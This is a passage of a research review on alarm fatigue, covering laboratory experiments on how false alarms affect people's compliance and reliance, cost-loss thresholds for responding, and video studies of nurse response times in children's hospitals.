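| 30% | 47% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 70% | 84% |

Each of these averages comes from only a handful of students. Manzey and colleagues treat the 30% group as true matchers because 47% did not differ significantly from 30%, but a nonsignificant result from five people is weak evidence. The 17-point gap is as large as the one in the 50% group, which was significant. All four averages suggest that these students knew most alarms might be false but did not like to ignore them.

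Matching was also much less common here than among Bliss and colleagues' students. In the three groups with PPVs of 30% to 70%, the range closest to the earlier study, about half the students answered nearly all or nearly none of the alarms, compared with about 10% in 1995. Precise information about the odds may explain this, since a person who knows that 70% of the alarms are false, and gains nothing from guessing, has a clear reason to ignore them all. Practice had the same effect, as average response rates became more extreme in the second half. The two studies may also have differed because of their tasks or how each team classified response patterns.

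The students who ignored the most alarms in this experiment also had the fewest to deal with, so the number of alarms can't explain why they ignored them. With the system's stated accuracy, the group with 10% true alarms would have received about 42 alarms per 100 containers, and the group with 90% true alarms about 73.

The reason false alarms had this effect is less clear. The students may have worked out which response would give the best result, as Getty and colleagues' participants seem to have done. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a 2016 dissertation, argues instead that false alarms reduce trust in the system, and that lower trust makes people respond less. If a detector improves, people who calculate should respond more as soon as they learn the new odds, while people who have lost trust may need to see many true alarms first. Manzey and colleagues' experiment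 can't separate the two explanations because they gave their students both a track record and the exact odds.

For alarms that nobody can check, Manzey and colleagues recommend automating the response if more than half are true, because people will respond to nearly all of them anyway. If most are false but a miss would be disastrous, they recommend giving the operator binding instructions instead of a choice. Airline pilots already work this way with their collision-avoidance system. The first recommendation goes too far if responding to a false alarm does serious damage, since the experiment gave the same small penalty for responding to a false alarm as for ignoring a true one.

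### When people can check first

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 new students a way to check whether an alarm was true. A student could open a menu, select the container and look at an image of the heat inside it, which was always accurate. The check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not order chemicals.

The researchers expected students to check mainly when half the alarms were true, because that was when students would be most uncertain. At a PPV of 10%, ignoring an alarm is right nine times in ten, and at 90%, obeying one is right just as often, so the researchers expected students in those two groups not to bother checking.

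They were right only about the reliable alarms. At a PPV of 90%, the most common response was to obey the alarm without checking it. But students whose alarms were 90% false kept checking almost all of them, even though the checks repeatedly found nothing wrong. In the groups with PPVs of 10% and 30%, only two of the 32 students ignored more than half the alarms in the second block, and nobody ignored 90% of them.

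As a result, students made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They made the right decision about 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but about 87% when 90% were true, because they then obeyed many false alarms without checking them. The scoring doesn't explain this asymmetry, since a miss and an unnecessary rework carried the same penalty. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students still felt a miss was worse, perhaps because of the story about a chemical plant, or that people generally find it easier to forgive an error made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it.

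In a third experiment, 60 students had to inspect both temperature and pressure, so each check took about 14 seconds instead of eight. They checked slightly less overall, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three of them ignored more than 80% of the alarms.

Adding more work changed the pattern. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students did the original eight-second check but also had to exchange coolant in the plant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. The group with 10% true alarms ignored most alarms, and three of its 12 members ignored more than 90%.

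| Share of alarms that were true | No check possible | 8-second check | 14-second check | 8-second check and extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mostly ignored | Mostly checked | Mostly checked | Mostly ignored |
| 30% | Split | Mostly checked | Mostly checked | Mostly checked |
| 50% | Split | Mostly checked | Mostly checked | Mostly checked |
| 70% | Mostly obeyed | Mostly checked | Mostly checked | Mostly obeyed |
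| 90% | Mostly obeyed | Mostly obeyed | Mostly obeyed | Mostly obeyed |

Manzey and colleagues call the behavior in the second experiment "over-checking", arguing that it used up effort students could have spent on the other task. In the three groups with PPVs of 50% or less, students placed about 61 correct orders per block, compared with about 75 in the first experiment, a loss of about 21 points at 1.5 points per order. At a PPV of 10%, checking all of the roughly 42 alarms in a block would earn about 17 points more than ignoring them all, slightly less than the points lost on orders. At 30%, the gain would be about 56 points, far more than the loss. This is a rough comparison between different groups of students, but it suggests that over-checking was a small problem at worst, and only for the least reliable alarms.

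### What silence means to people

People respond to an alarm system's silence as well as to its alarms. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and refraining from action or checks during silence "reliance". Manzey and colleagues broadly found that false alarms reduced compliance and misses reduced reliance. When students could check, they were very sensitive to misses. They checked almost none of the green lights when 98% were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. With the extra task, the same drop in accuracy raised checks only to about 9%.

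Other experiments suggest that false alarms can reduce reliance as well. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, showed 72 students a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. An automated aid indicated whether a 3 was present. Students could then answer at once or give up two points to see the picture for another three seconds, with ten points at stake on the answer. Some students worked with an aid prone to false alarms, whose positive indications were correct 60% of the time and whose negative indications were correct 80% of the time.

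Half of the students believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half believed they were sorting tissue with a decision aid. The scoring was the same for both tasks. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms looked again more often than anyone else when the task was cancer screening, but less often than anyone else when it was tissue sorting. In the cancer version, they also frequently rechecked the aid's negative indications, perhaps because its false alarms had made them doubt those too.

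This explanation may not be right. Students also rechecked negative indications more than positive ones when both were correct 80% of the time, so they may have been afraid of missing something. Wiczorek and Meyer lean toward that view.

Some evidence favors accepting more false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, an experiment on cockpit traffic displays, found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task, and that systems prone to misses appeared to hurt performance. If a system often misses traffic, the pilot has to keep watching for it even when no alarm sounds, which defeats much of the purpose of an alarm. But the ratio of false alarms to misses doesn't determine the PPV. At the same four-to-one ratio, 71% of alarms are true in a system with 100 hits, 40 false alarms and 10 misses, but only about 2% are true in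 one with 10 hits, 400 false alarms and 100 misses.

### From students to staff

The students in these experiments risked little. Manzey and colleagues paid them €7 for taking part and a bonus of at most €15. Wiczorek and Meyer found that the word "cancer" alone can make people more careful, so real patients might have a stronger effect. But a nurse who has walked to the bed for hundreds of harmless alarms has learned that most alarms don't mean a patient is in danger. We can't tell from the experiments which influence is stronger.

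Professionals also have cues that the students lacked. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, nothing about a red light indicated whether it was true. A nurse may know that an alarm comes from a patient brushing his teeth, and an analyst may recognize a rule that often raises false alarms. People can learn such cues through practice. In *Training time estimation to improve alarm reactions*, 56 undergraduates had five training sessions in judging whether an alarm was true from the time since an earlier sensor signal. Staff with good cues could ignore many alarms and still catch most real emergencies, so a low response rate may be less dangerous in a hospital than in a laboratory, though it may be more dangerous if staff trust their cues too much.

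The encouraging results on checking depend on a check that is quick and always right. A tier-1 analyst examining an alert has to search several sources and may still be unsure afterward. Manzey and colleagues varied how long a check took but not how reliable it was, so their results don't show whether people would check as consistently if the checks were often inconclusive.

These experiments were also short. Manzey and colleagues' first two experiments each had two blocks of about 13 minutes after the practice. Even in that time, the responses of students who could not check became more extreme, while students who could check ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first. Neither trend can safely be extended to months on a ward or in a SOC.

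Very low PPVs are hard to study in such short sessions. Students for whom 10% of alarms were true received about four true alarms per block. At the same pace, a student for whom one alarm in a thousand was true would wait about five hours for a true one, or more than 50 hours at the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues measured for true attacks. Checking every alarm would also become impossible at some point. Yang and colleagues' SOC had 13,764 alerts a day left after automatic blocking, and one person would need almost 31 hours to check them all at eight seconds each.

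## When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

When someone ignores an alarm and a patient dies or an attacker gets in, most people blame the person who ignored it. The argument behind that judgment has four steps:

1. An alarm means that there may be danger.
2. Responding costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.
3. A competent person who knows this responds to every alarm.
4. Anyone who doesn't respond is therefore careless, tired or badly trained.

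Accident investigators see the alarms that people wrongly ignored but hardly ever the ones that people rightly ignored, because they start from accidents. This limits what we can conclude from the analyses that Manzey and colleagues cite, which trace a significant number of accidents and incidents in aviation and process control to inappropriate responses to alarms.

Discounting an unreliable alarm can be sound judgment. Someone who has answered 99 false alarms has good evidence that the hundredth is probably false too. It may still signal danger, but "may" covers a 90% chance as well as a 0.01% chance. One response usually takes little effort, but when the positive predictive value (PPV) is low, a person has to respond many times for each danger averted. Whether ignoring an alarm is reasonable therefore depends on how likely it is to be real and how the work of responding compares with the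 harm it could prevent.

### The response threshold

Let C be the cost of responding to an alarm, and L the loss that a response averts if the alarm is true. Someone who responds pays C whether the alarm is true or false. Someone who doesn't respond loses nothing if it is false and L if it is true, which averages PPV × L. To keep average costs as low as possible, a person should respond when

**PPV × L > C**

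or, equivalently, when the PPV is higher than C ÷ L.

Suppose 1% of a ward's alarms are actionable, as in the pediatric ward in Paine and colleagues' review. Suppose also that each visit to the bed takes three minutes of a nurse's time at $60 an hour, and so costs $3, and that a prompt response to an actionable alarm prevents $10,000 worth of harm on average. Answering 100 alarms then costs $300 and prevents $10,000 worth of harm, so the nurse should answer all of them, even though 99 of the visits will achieve nothing. With these costs, ignoring the alarms becomes reasonable only when fewer than about one in 3,300 is actionable.

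The $3 cost is for a nurse who would otherwise be doing routine work. If leaving another patient in the middle of a procedure carried a 2% risk of equally serious harm, the visit would cost about $200, more than its expected benefit of $100. L can also be close to zero when the alarm is accurate, as with the San Francisco patient's repeated alarms for persistent atrial fibrillation.

For a security example, suppose an analyst takes ten minutes to investigate an alert, also at $60 an hour, and catching a real attack at this stage prevents a $50,000 loss. C is then $10, and the threshold is one true alert in 5,000. In Yang and colleagues' data, about one alert in 10,000 came from a true attack, so an investigation would prevent $5 in losses on average and cost $10. Even $5 is an overestimate, because nearly all of the true alerts came from a single break-in, which an analyst could stop only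 once.

If the average loss were $500,000 instead, investigating would seem worthwhile at $50 an alert. But at ten minutes each, investigating one day's 13,764 unblocked alerts at that SOC would take about 2,300 hours. An analyst who can't open every alert should compare each one with the best other use of those ten minutes, which may be worth far more than $10. Disconnecting a server costs more than investigating, so it needs a higher PPV to be worthwhile.

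The person in either example can judge each alarm separately, by the chance that it is true given everything they know. An analyst could reasonably skip password-guessing alerts about outside machines and open every one about a machine inside the network.

People can often check an alarm before responding fully. If a check costs K and is always accurate, the average cost of checking first is K + PPV × C, since the person then responds only to true alarms. On the ward above, a 15-second look at the central station would cost 25 cents, so checking first would average 28 cents an alarm, compared with $3 for walking to the bed each time. When PPV is low, almost any reliable check that costs less than the full response is worth making.

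The rule also assumes that people care only about average costs. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) points out that attitudes to risk affect the value of a warning when the payoffs are unequal. A cautious person might respond below the threshold for the same reason that people buy insurance even though it costs them more on average than it pays out.

### What probability matching costs

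If nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, the rule implies responding to all of them or none. Most of the students Bliss and colleagues tested instead responded to roughly the proportion of alarms they expected to be true.

Suppose that 75% of alarms are true and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, but someone who matches that rate by answering a random 75% of alarms is right only 62.5% of the time. That total comes from answering true alarms (75% × 75%, or 56.25%) and ignoring false ones (25% × 25%, or 6.25%). Under Manzey and colleagues' scoring of two points for a right decision and minus two for a wrong one, a person facing 100 such alarms would earn 100 points by always responding and 50 by matching.

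When only 25% of alarms are true (a PPV of 25%), ignoring every alarm is the most accurate policy, but it may not be the cheapest if a miss costs more than a false alarm. The next table is for a hypothetical case in which responding costs $1 and averts a $10 loss if the alarm is true.

| Policy at a PPV of 25% | Right decisions | Average cost of 100 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every alarm | 25% | $100 |
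| Answer a random 25% | 62.5% | $212.50 |
| Ignore every alarm | 75% | $250 |

With these payoffs, the least accurate policy is the cheapest. But if responding cost $9 instead of $1, ignoring every alarm would be cheaper than responding even at a PPV of 75%, even though ignoring them would be wrong three times out of four.

Matching never does better than both answering every alarm and ignoring every alarm, whatever the payoffs. Someone who answers a random share *q* of alarms has an average loss of *q* × C + (1 − *q*) × PPV × L per alarm. This loss changes linearly with *q*, so it is lowest at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1, unless C equals PPV × L, in which case every policy has the same average loss.

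Ignoring alarms also frees time for other work. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment where students couldn't check alarms, the groups with PPVs of 50% or less ignored many alarms and completed more chemical orders than the other groups. The researchers therefore describe ignoring nearly all alarms as rational when the PPV is low.

Outside the laboratory, staff can have good reasons to answer a few alarms that fall below the threshold. A SOC that never opens a certain kind of alert may not notice when the rule behind it improves. An attacker may also learn which alerts nobody opens, and occasional random checks make that knowledge less useful.

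### Compliance and reliance

The response threshold covers what to do when an alarm sounds, but people also have to decide how far to trust its silence. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students do a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production plant, with the help of a warning indicator. He varied how valid the warnings were and how close the indicator was to the object that students had to judge. The students partly adjusted to the validity of the warnings, but they kept responding to warnings with no validity until the end of the experiment, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. These warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display the students had to read.

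Meyer suggested that compliance and reliance might be two separate dimensions of trust in a warning system. A nurse complies by going to the bed when the monitor sounds, and relies on the monitor by staying away while it is quiet.

Three years later, Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* analyzed how people ought to respond to warnings, and which features of the task and the operator affect how they do respond. According to the summary in Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, compliance should depend only on the PPV, and reliance only on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences during which there is no danger. By the same arithmetic as before, the chance of danger while the alarm is silent is 1 − NPV, so a check is worthwhile only if (1 − NPV) × L outweighs the burden of checking. The PPV isn't part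 of this calculation, so a rational person who receives more false alarms should comply less but rely on silence as much as before.

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave this way. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 30-second trials, and students had to press a key when they noticed. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that made 32 errors in 80 trials. These errors were all false alarms for one group, which gave a PPV of 56% and an NPV of 100%, and all misses for the other. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

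The group with false alarms had no reason to watch the gauge while the alarm was silent, but their joystick performance suggests they did. Before any alarm or failure occurred, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 in the group with misses and 131 or less in the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant. But in trials where the alarm correctly stayed silent throughout, the group with false alarms tracked significantly worse than the group with the perfect alarm.

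False alarms also reduced compliance. Students whose system gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm and 0.91 seconds for students who had to notice the same failures without an alarm. They still reported a failure after 93% of true alarms, so they were mostly checking the gauge before responding. They were also worse than the students without an alarm at telling failures from normal readings. When the system missed some failures instead, students did not respond more slowly to the alarms it did give.

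Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the loss of reliance. The group with false alarms heard 72 alarms, compared with eight in the group with misses, and the interruptions alone may have disturbed their tracking. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may have lowered trust in the system as a whole. Or the students may have watched the gauge so they could judge the next alarm quickly, though their slow responses count against this. The researchers also can't rule out a single underlying kind of trust from their data.

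Most alarms miss some events, so Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested aids that gave false alarms and also missed targets. Sixty students searched blurry images for a 3, much as in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, after seeing a red cue that indicated a 3 or a green cue that indicated none. In two groups, 90% of the green cues were correct. Students in these groups relied on the green cues when 95% of the red cues were correct, but showed no measurable reliance on them when only 75% of the red cues were. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on compliance with the red ones. Students got feedback after every decision and could see both cues, so it is less likely that false alarms mattered only because they were easier to notice than misses.

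This distrust made the students less accurate. Right answers and mistakes were worth the same number of points, and all four groups would have done better if they had followed the cues. Wiczorek and colleagues had only about 15 students in each group, so they could have failed to detect a small effect of misses on compliance. Still, the two experiments together make it likely that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, and the loss of reliance is hard to defend as sound judgment.

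### The case for tolerating false alarms

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, argue that accepting more misses to avoid false alarms can be a bad trade. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a traffic display warned them of aircraft on a collision course. With 80 aircraft per condition, the first system produced 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and the second 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

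Pilots distinguished conflicts from harmless traffic much better with the second system (d′ of 3.38 versus 1.89), and their tracking error was lower (245 versus 274). They responded to conflicts more slowly when the tracking task was easy, but not when it was hard. The slower responses may be a mild cry-wolf effect.

The benefit for other work is doubtful. The two experiments used different pilots, the second system was slightly better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, and the researchers call the size of the improvement "somewhat unexplained". Colcombe's 2006 dissertation on the same kind of traffic display, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, reports that aids with more false alarms worsened performance on tracking and memory tasks.

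The second system also had a PPV of about 70%, far higher than most hospital or security alarms. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems with PPVs well below 50%, where the cry-wolf effect might be much stronger. Dixon and colleagues' alarm, with a PPV of 56%, already did more harm than good, though their gauge was also unusually hard to check.

### Setting a threshold for listeners who lose trust

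In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) treat the boy in Aesop's fable as a forecaster who honestly estimates the chance of a wolf, rather than as the usual liar. They assume that each time six villagers run to help, each loses an hour's work worth $10, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The cost of responding (C) is then $60 and the loss from an attack (L) is $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%. As many as 90% of his warnings could be false. The villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms, which on these figures was too early.

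A forecaster who expects this reaction may do better with a higher warning threshold. In the simplest model, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and the share of listeners who act equals the warning threshold. If the cost of acting is negligible, the model gives these results:

| Warn when the probability exceeds | Listeners who act | Losses preceded by a warning | Losses averted |
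|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99% | 10% |
| 58% | 58% | 66% | 38% |
| 90% | 90% | 19% | 17% |

A low threshold produces warnings before nearly every loss, but hardly anyone acts on them. Raising the threshold until nearly everyone acts leaves too few warnings. The best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office was using for its early warnings of severe weather. Roulston and Smith suggest that public distrust of false alarms might justify the Met Office's threshold, which would otherwise look too high.

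The model's listeners are very intolerant of false alarms. With a 10% threshold, 55% of warnings would be true, but only one listener in ten would act. At a similar PPV, the students in Manzey and colleagues' study responded to roughly half of their alarms. Roulston and Smith also modeled more tolerant listeners, 63% of whom would act at a 10% threshold. With a cost–loss ratio (C ÷ L) of 1%, the best threshold for these listeners was about 30%, and using it instead of a 1% threshold cut average costs by more than half.

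Raising the threshold lowered costs by less than 5%, however, when confident forecasts were rare and listeners were intolerant of false alarms. Those listeners acted only on near-certain warnings, which the forecaster could seldom give, so only a better detector would help much in that case. These conditions are probably closer to those in a SOC. The researchers also had no measurements of how compliance falls as false alarms increase. They note that the drop may depend on recent experience and on what other people do, so the best threshold could change over time.

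Roulston and Smith would prefer forecasters to publish the probability and let listeners apply their own cost–loss ratios, so that forecasters don't have to guess listeners' costs or patience. Alarms could likewise indicate how likely the danger is, but Wickens and Colcombe tried adding an intermediate warning for uncertain conflicts and found no general benefit. In their first experiment, tracking was slightly worse with it. Pilots who are busy with another task may not have enough attention for a finer distinction.

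### When one person pays and another loses

The villagers in the fable lose an hour's work if they answer a false alarm and the sheep if they ignore a real one, so the threshold for responding that is best for the village is also best for them. On a ward, the nurse has to walk over to check each alarm, but the patient is harmed if a real one is ignored, so the threshold that is best for the nurse may not be best for the patient.

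In the earlier example, answering an alarm with a PPV of 1% cost $3 and averted an average of $100 in harm to the patient. Suppose the nurse's own share of a $10,000 loss, in blame and distress, came to $200. Answering would then save the nurse only $2 on average, less than the $3 cost of answering. A purely self-interested nurse would ignore the alarm, and the patient would be much worse off.

Fear of blame can also make people respond too often. The over-reporting that Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described protects the analyst but leaves the customer to deal with the extra reports. Similarly, a patient-monitor manufacturer that worries about lawsuits doesn't have to send nurses to the bedside, so a very low alarm threshold can be reasonable for it even if it is too low for the hospital.

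## Alarm fatigue among hospital nurses

The students who ignored alarms in laboratory experiments had worked with them for less than an hour, whereas nurses hear alarms for years. Two video studies at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia tested whether false alarms make nurses slower to respond. In the first, nurses responded more slowly when a patient's monitor had recently given many nonactionable alarms. The second study, which was larger and controlled for other influences, found no such effect. Nurses in both studies often took about ten minutes to respond, but in the second they reached the few patients who needed help in under a minute on average.

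### Definitions and measures

Clinicians use "alarm fatigue" for a behavior, a mental state and sometimes the noise. The editorial *Alarm fatigue* (2016) uses it for slower and sometimes absent responses caused by more alarms. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (2026) calls it a state of sensory overload and desensitization. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* defines it as excessive exposure to the monitor's signals, which is the supposed cause of the fatigue. By that definition, every nurse on a noisy unit has alarm fatigue, even one who responds promptly to every emergency.

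Researchers who study alarm fatigue as a mental state usually rely on questionnaires. Ali and Alharbi (2024), in *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, gave 216 nurses at two hospitals in Mecca 13 statements about how they react to alarms. Each answer scored 0 to 4, for a maximum total of 52. The average total was 30, and 62.5% of the nurses fell into the "medium" band. Nurses who estimated that less than 30% of alarms were nonactionable averaged 27.6, while those who estimated more than 70% averaged 35.4.

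That difference fits the cry-wolf effect, but each nurse supplied both numbers, and someone who is fed up with alarms may overestimate how many are useless. The scoring is also unclear. Ali and Alharbi say that two of the statements are scored in reverse, but they describe the same scoring for those two as for the other 11, from 0 for "always" to 4 for "never". They also selected nurses partly for having had problems with the sound of alarms, so the 62.5% can't be taken as typical.

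Response time, the interval between an alarm and the nurse's arrival, is easier to define than fatigue. A missed alarm is one that signals an emergency but gets no response in time. A nurse who finds alarms exhausting may still answer them quickly, and one who takes ten minutes to check a harmless dip in oxygen may still run to a cardiac arrest. Nurses can also miss an emergency because they are out of earshot or busy with another patient, rather than fatigued.

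### Slower responses in Philadelphia

ECRI (2015), an organization that evaluates medical technology, describes how a team led by the pediatrician Christopher Bonafide set out to measure alarm fatigue objectively by comparing the response times of nurses who had just heard very few false alarms with those of nurses who had heard many. The team chose video over the traditional method of having a researcher follow a nurse through a shift.

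*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) is based on 210 hours of video of 36 nurses and 40 children, filmed in 40 sessions. Half the sessions took place in intensive care, with children whose hearts or lungs were failing, and half on a general ward. Up to six small cameras covered the monitor, the patient, and every door and window through which a nurse could look in. Response time ran from the start of the alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in from outside.

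The researchers timed only alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room and that were of a type that could signal a threat to life. For each one, they counted the nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. They therefore had to exclude the first two hours of every session, which left 647 timed alarms, 219 in intensive care and 428 on the ward.

Only 12.9% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 1.0% of those on the ward were actionable, so most of the response times were for alarms that required no action. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. Nurses responded faster where a larger share of the alarms was actionable, but the intensive care nurses also had one or two patients each, compared with two to four on the ward.

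The next table gives response times in minutes at three levels of recent exposure.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, observed median | Intensive care, modeled | Ward, observed median | Ward, modeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

The modeled response times rise steadily with exposure in both places, but the observed median on the ward was lowest at the highest exposure. The model assumes that more exposure lengthens all response times by the same factor, which on the ward was about two between the lowest and highest levels. The observed times did not change uniformly. After 80 or more nonactionable alarms, ward nurses answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than at the lowest level, but they took 57.6 minutes to answer three-quarters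 of them, compared with 17.8 minutes at the lowest level.

If that pattern is real, it is more worrying than a general slowdown of a few minutes. But the highest level on the ward included only 58 timed alarms, which may have come from a few children, and the highest level in intensive care included 27. The difference between the two upper levels was not statistically significant in either place (P = 0.15 in intensive care and 0.09 on the ward, where the researchers required less than 0.0167). The data support a difference in response time between fewer than 30 recent nonactionable alarms and 30 or more, but they don't establish that responses keep getting slower as the number grows.

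The sample was also too small for the researchers to adjust for workload, severity of illness, or anything else about the nurses and patients. They filmed only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., and first approached nurses whose patients had the highest alarm rates. Being on camera may have made the nurses faster, and four of the 36 said it had.

Even without these problems, the study could not distinguish doubt about one patient's alarms from desensitization to alarms in general, because the researchers counted nonactionable alarms and timed responses for the same patient. A nurse who has seen a restless baby set off 80 alarms by kicking has good reason to doubt the next one from that baby but may still hurry to the child next door, while a nurse desensitized to alarms in general would be slow to respond to both. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to count the alarms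 from all of a nurse's patients, and this team filmed two patients of the same nurse at once on only three occasions.

Bonafide and colleagues knew of one earlier study that linked alarm exposure to response time (Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, 2013). It used time stamps from a monitor notification system to measure how quickly nurses responded to low-oxygen alarms in adults recovering from orthopedic surgery. According to Bonafide and colleagues, nurses took significantly longer to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms than to the others. This comparison has the same weakness, since patients who set off many alarms may differ from the rest in other ways, and their nurses have more alarms to answer.

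### The larger study

Bonafide's team returned to one of the hospital's medical units between July 2014 and November 2015 and recorded 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses. This time, they had enough data to analyze many influences on response time together. They published the results in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2017. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect how quickly nurses responded.

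Several other things did. These are the adjusted response times that Healio reports, in minutes.

| Faster responses | Minutes | Slower responses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse had one patient | 3.5 | Nurse had more than two | 10.6 |
| Nurse had under a year's experience | 4.4 | A year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient on the complex care service | 5.3 | Other patients | 11.1 |
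| Earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 | None had | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

Most of this fits the response threshold. Ignoring an alarm for a lethal rhythm risks the most harm, and an alarm from a child who has already needed help is more likely to be true. In their 2015 paper, the researchers suspected that nurses would respond faster to a patient they had recently rescued. A nurse with one patient also gives up less by going to look, and a parent in the room can call for help. Bonafide and colleagues theorize that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening.

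The 2017 result deserves more weight than the 2015 ward result, which was uneven, because the 2017 sample was larger and the analysis accounted for other explanations. But the 2017 study did not include intensive care, so it can't confirm or refute the earlier finding there that the observed median rose tenfold between the lowest and highest exposure. That finding is still unadjusted.

A two-hour window also reveals little about slower changes. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* distinguishes acute fatigue, which passes with rest, from chronic fatigue, and states that the literature doesn't make clear which kind alarm fatigue is. If a nurse has learned over several years that about one alarm in a hundred matters, another 50 false alarms in one afternoon may change their response very little. The nurse could be thoroughly desensitized and still show no effect of recent alarms.

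Two of the study's results might be signs of longer-term fatigue. Nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond as newer ones, and responses became a little slower with each hour of a shift. HealthDay used that explanation in its 2017 headline, *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time*. It may be right, but experienced nurses may instead be better at recognizing alarms that can wait, and nurses near the end of a shift may be tired for reasons other than alarms.

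The best evidence on this question is how quickly nurses responded to actionable alarms, which made up only 50 of the 11,745. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, reports that nurses responded to these in under a minute on average, and takes this as a sign that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. Desensitized nurses would presumably have been slow to answer these alarms too. However, children who needed help may have been more likely to have a nurse nearby, and an average could hide one or two very late responses. The summary also doesn't give separate times for new and experienced nurses, which would show whether experience slows responses to real emergencies too.

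Nurses' own explanations also suggest that they use judgment when responding to alarms. For *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), Schondelmeyer and colleagues observed nine nurses at another large children's hospital and concluded that nurses rely on clinical and contextual details to decide how to respond. Few of the responses led to an intervention. The nurse was already in the patient's room for 162 of the 207 responses observed over 61.3 hours, according to Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019). Studies that time a nurse's arrival leave out responses by nurses who are already in the room.

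### What neonatal nurses respond to

*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) compared what nurses said about alarms with what they did in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit, where each baby has a private room and nurses receive all critical alarms on handheld devices. Fifty-six of the unit's 62 nurses filled in a questionnaire. For ten babies chosen because they were likely to set off many alarms, a camera on top of the monitor photographed the door every five seconds, for almost 2,400 hours in total.

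The cameras captured 5,451 critical alarms. Typically, a nurse was already in the room for about a third of a baby's alarms. When no nurse was there, one came within 90 seconds for 26% of alarms. On the questionnaire, most nurses called critical alarms clinically relevant, yet only 23% said they go straight to the room when one sounds. Nurses look at the handheld first and consider what they know about the baby. They also did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle in a shift. Nurses can therefore have a low response rate without feeling overwhelmed or thinking the alarms are worthless.

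Nurses stayed away partly because most of these alarms ended quickly. Half of the low-oxygen alarms that sounded with no nurse in the room lasted ten seconds or less, and half of the slow-heartbeat alarms lasted six seconds or less. A nurse at the other end of the corridor could not have arrived in time for most of them. Longer alarms were more likely to get a response, with each additional 20 seconds multiplying the odds by 1.15. The odds of a response were 1.47 times as high for slow-heartbeat alarms as for low-oxygen alarms, and 0.35 times as high for ventilator alarms as for low-oxygen alarms.

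Nurses also responded faster to unstable babies and more slowly to those with chronic illnesses. The number of alarms explains less of the difference in response times. The two babies with the most recorded alarms had 1,573 and 1,284, and nurses came within 90 seconds for 12% and 16% of them, respectively. The baby with the fewest had 75, and nurses came that quickly for only 8%. Ten babies are too few for firm conclusions, but these figures show no sign that nurses paid the least attention to the noisiest monitors.

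Nurses did not necessarily miss the other 74% of alarms, for which no nurse arrived within 90 seconds. They could check a baby's readings on the central screen or from another room, and the camera at the baby's door could not record those checks. Some delays could still be dangerous, such as waiting to see whether a dip in oxygen corrects itself. Joshi and colleagues cite research that links episodes of low oxygen lasting more than a minute with death and disability in babies born at 27 weeks or earlier.

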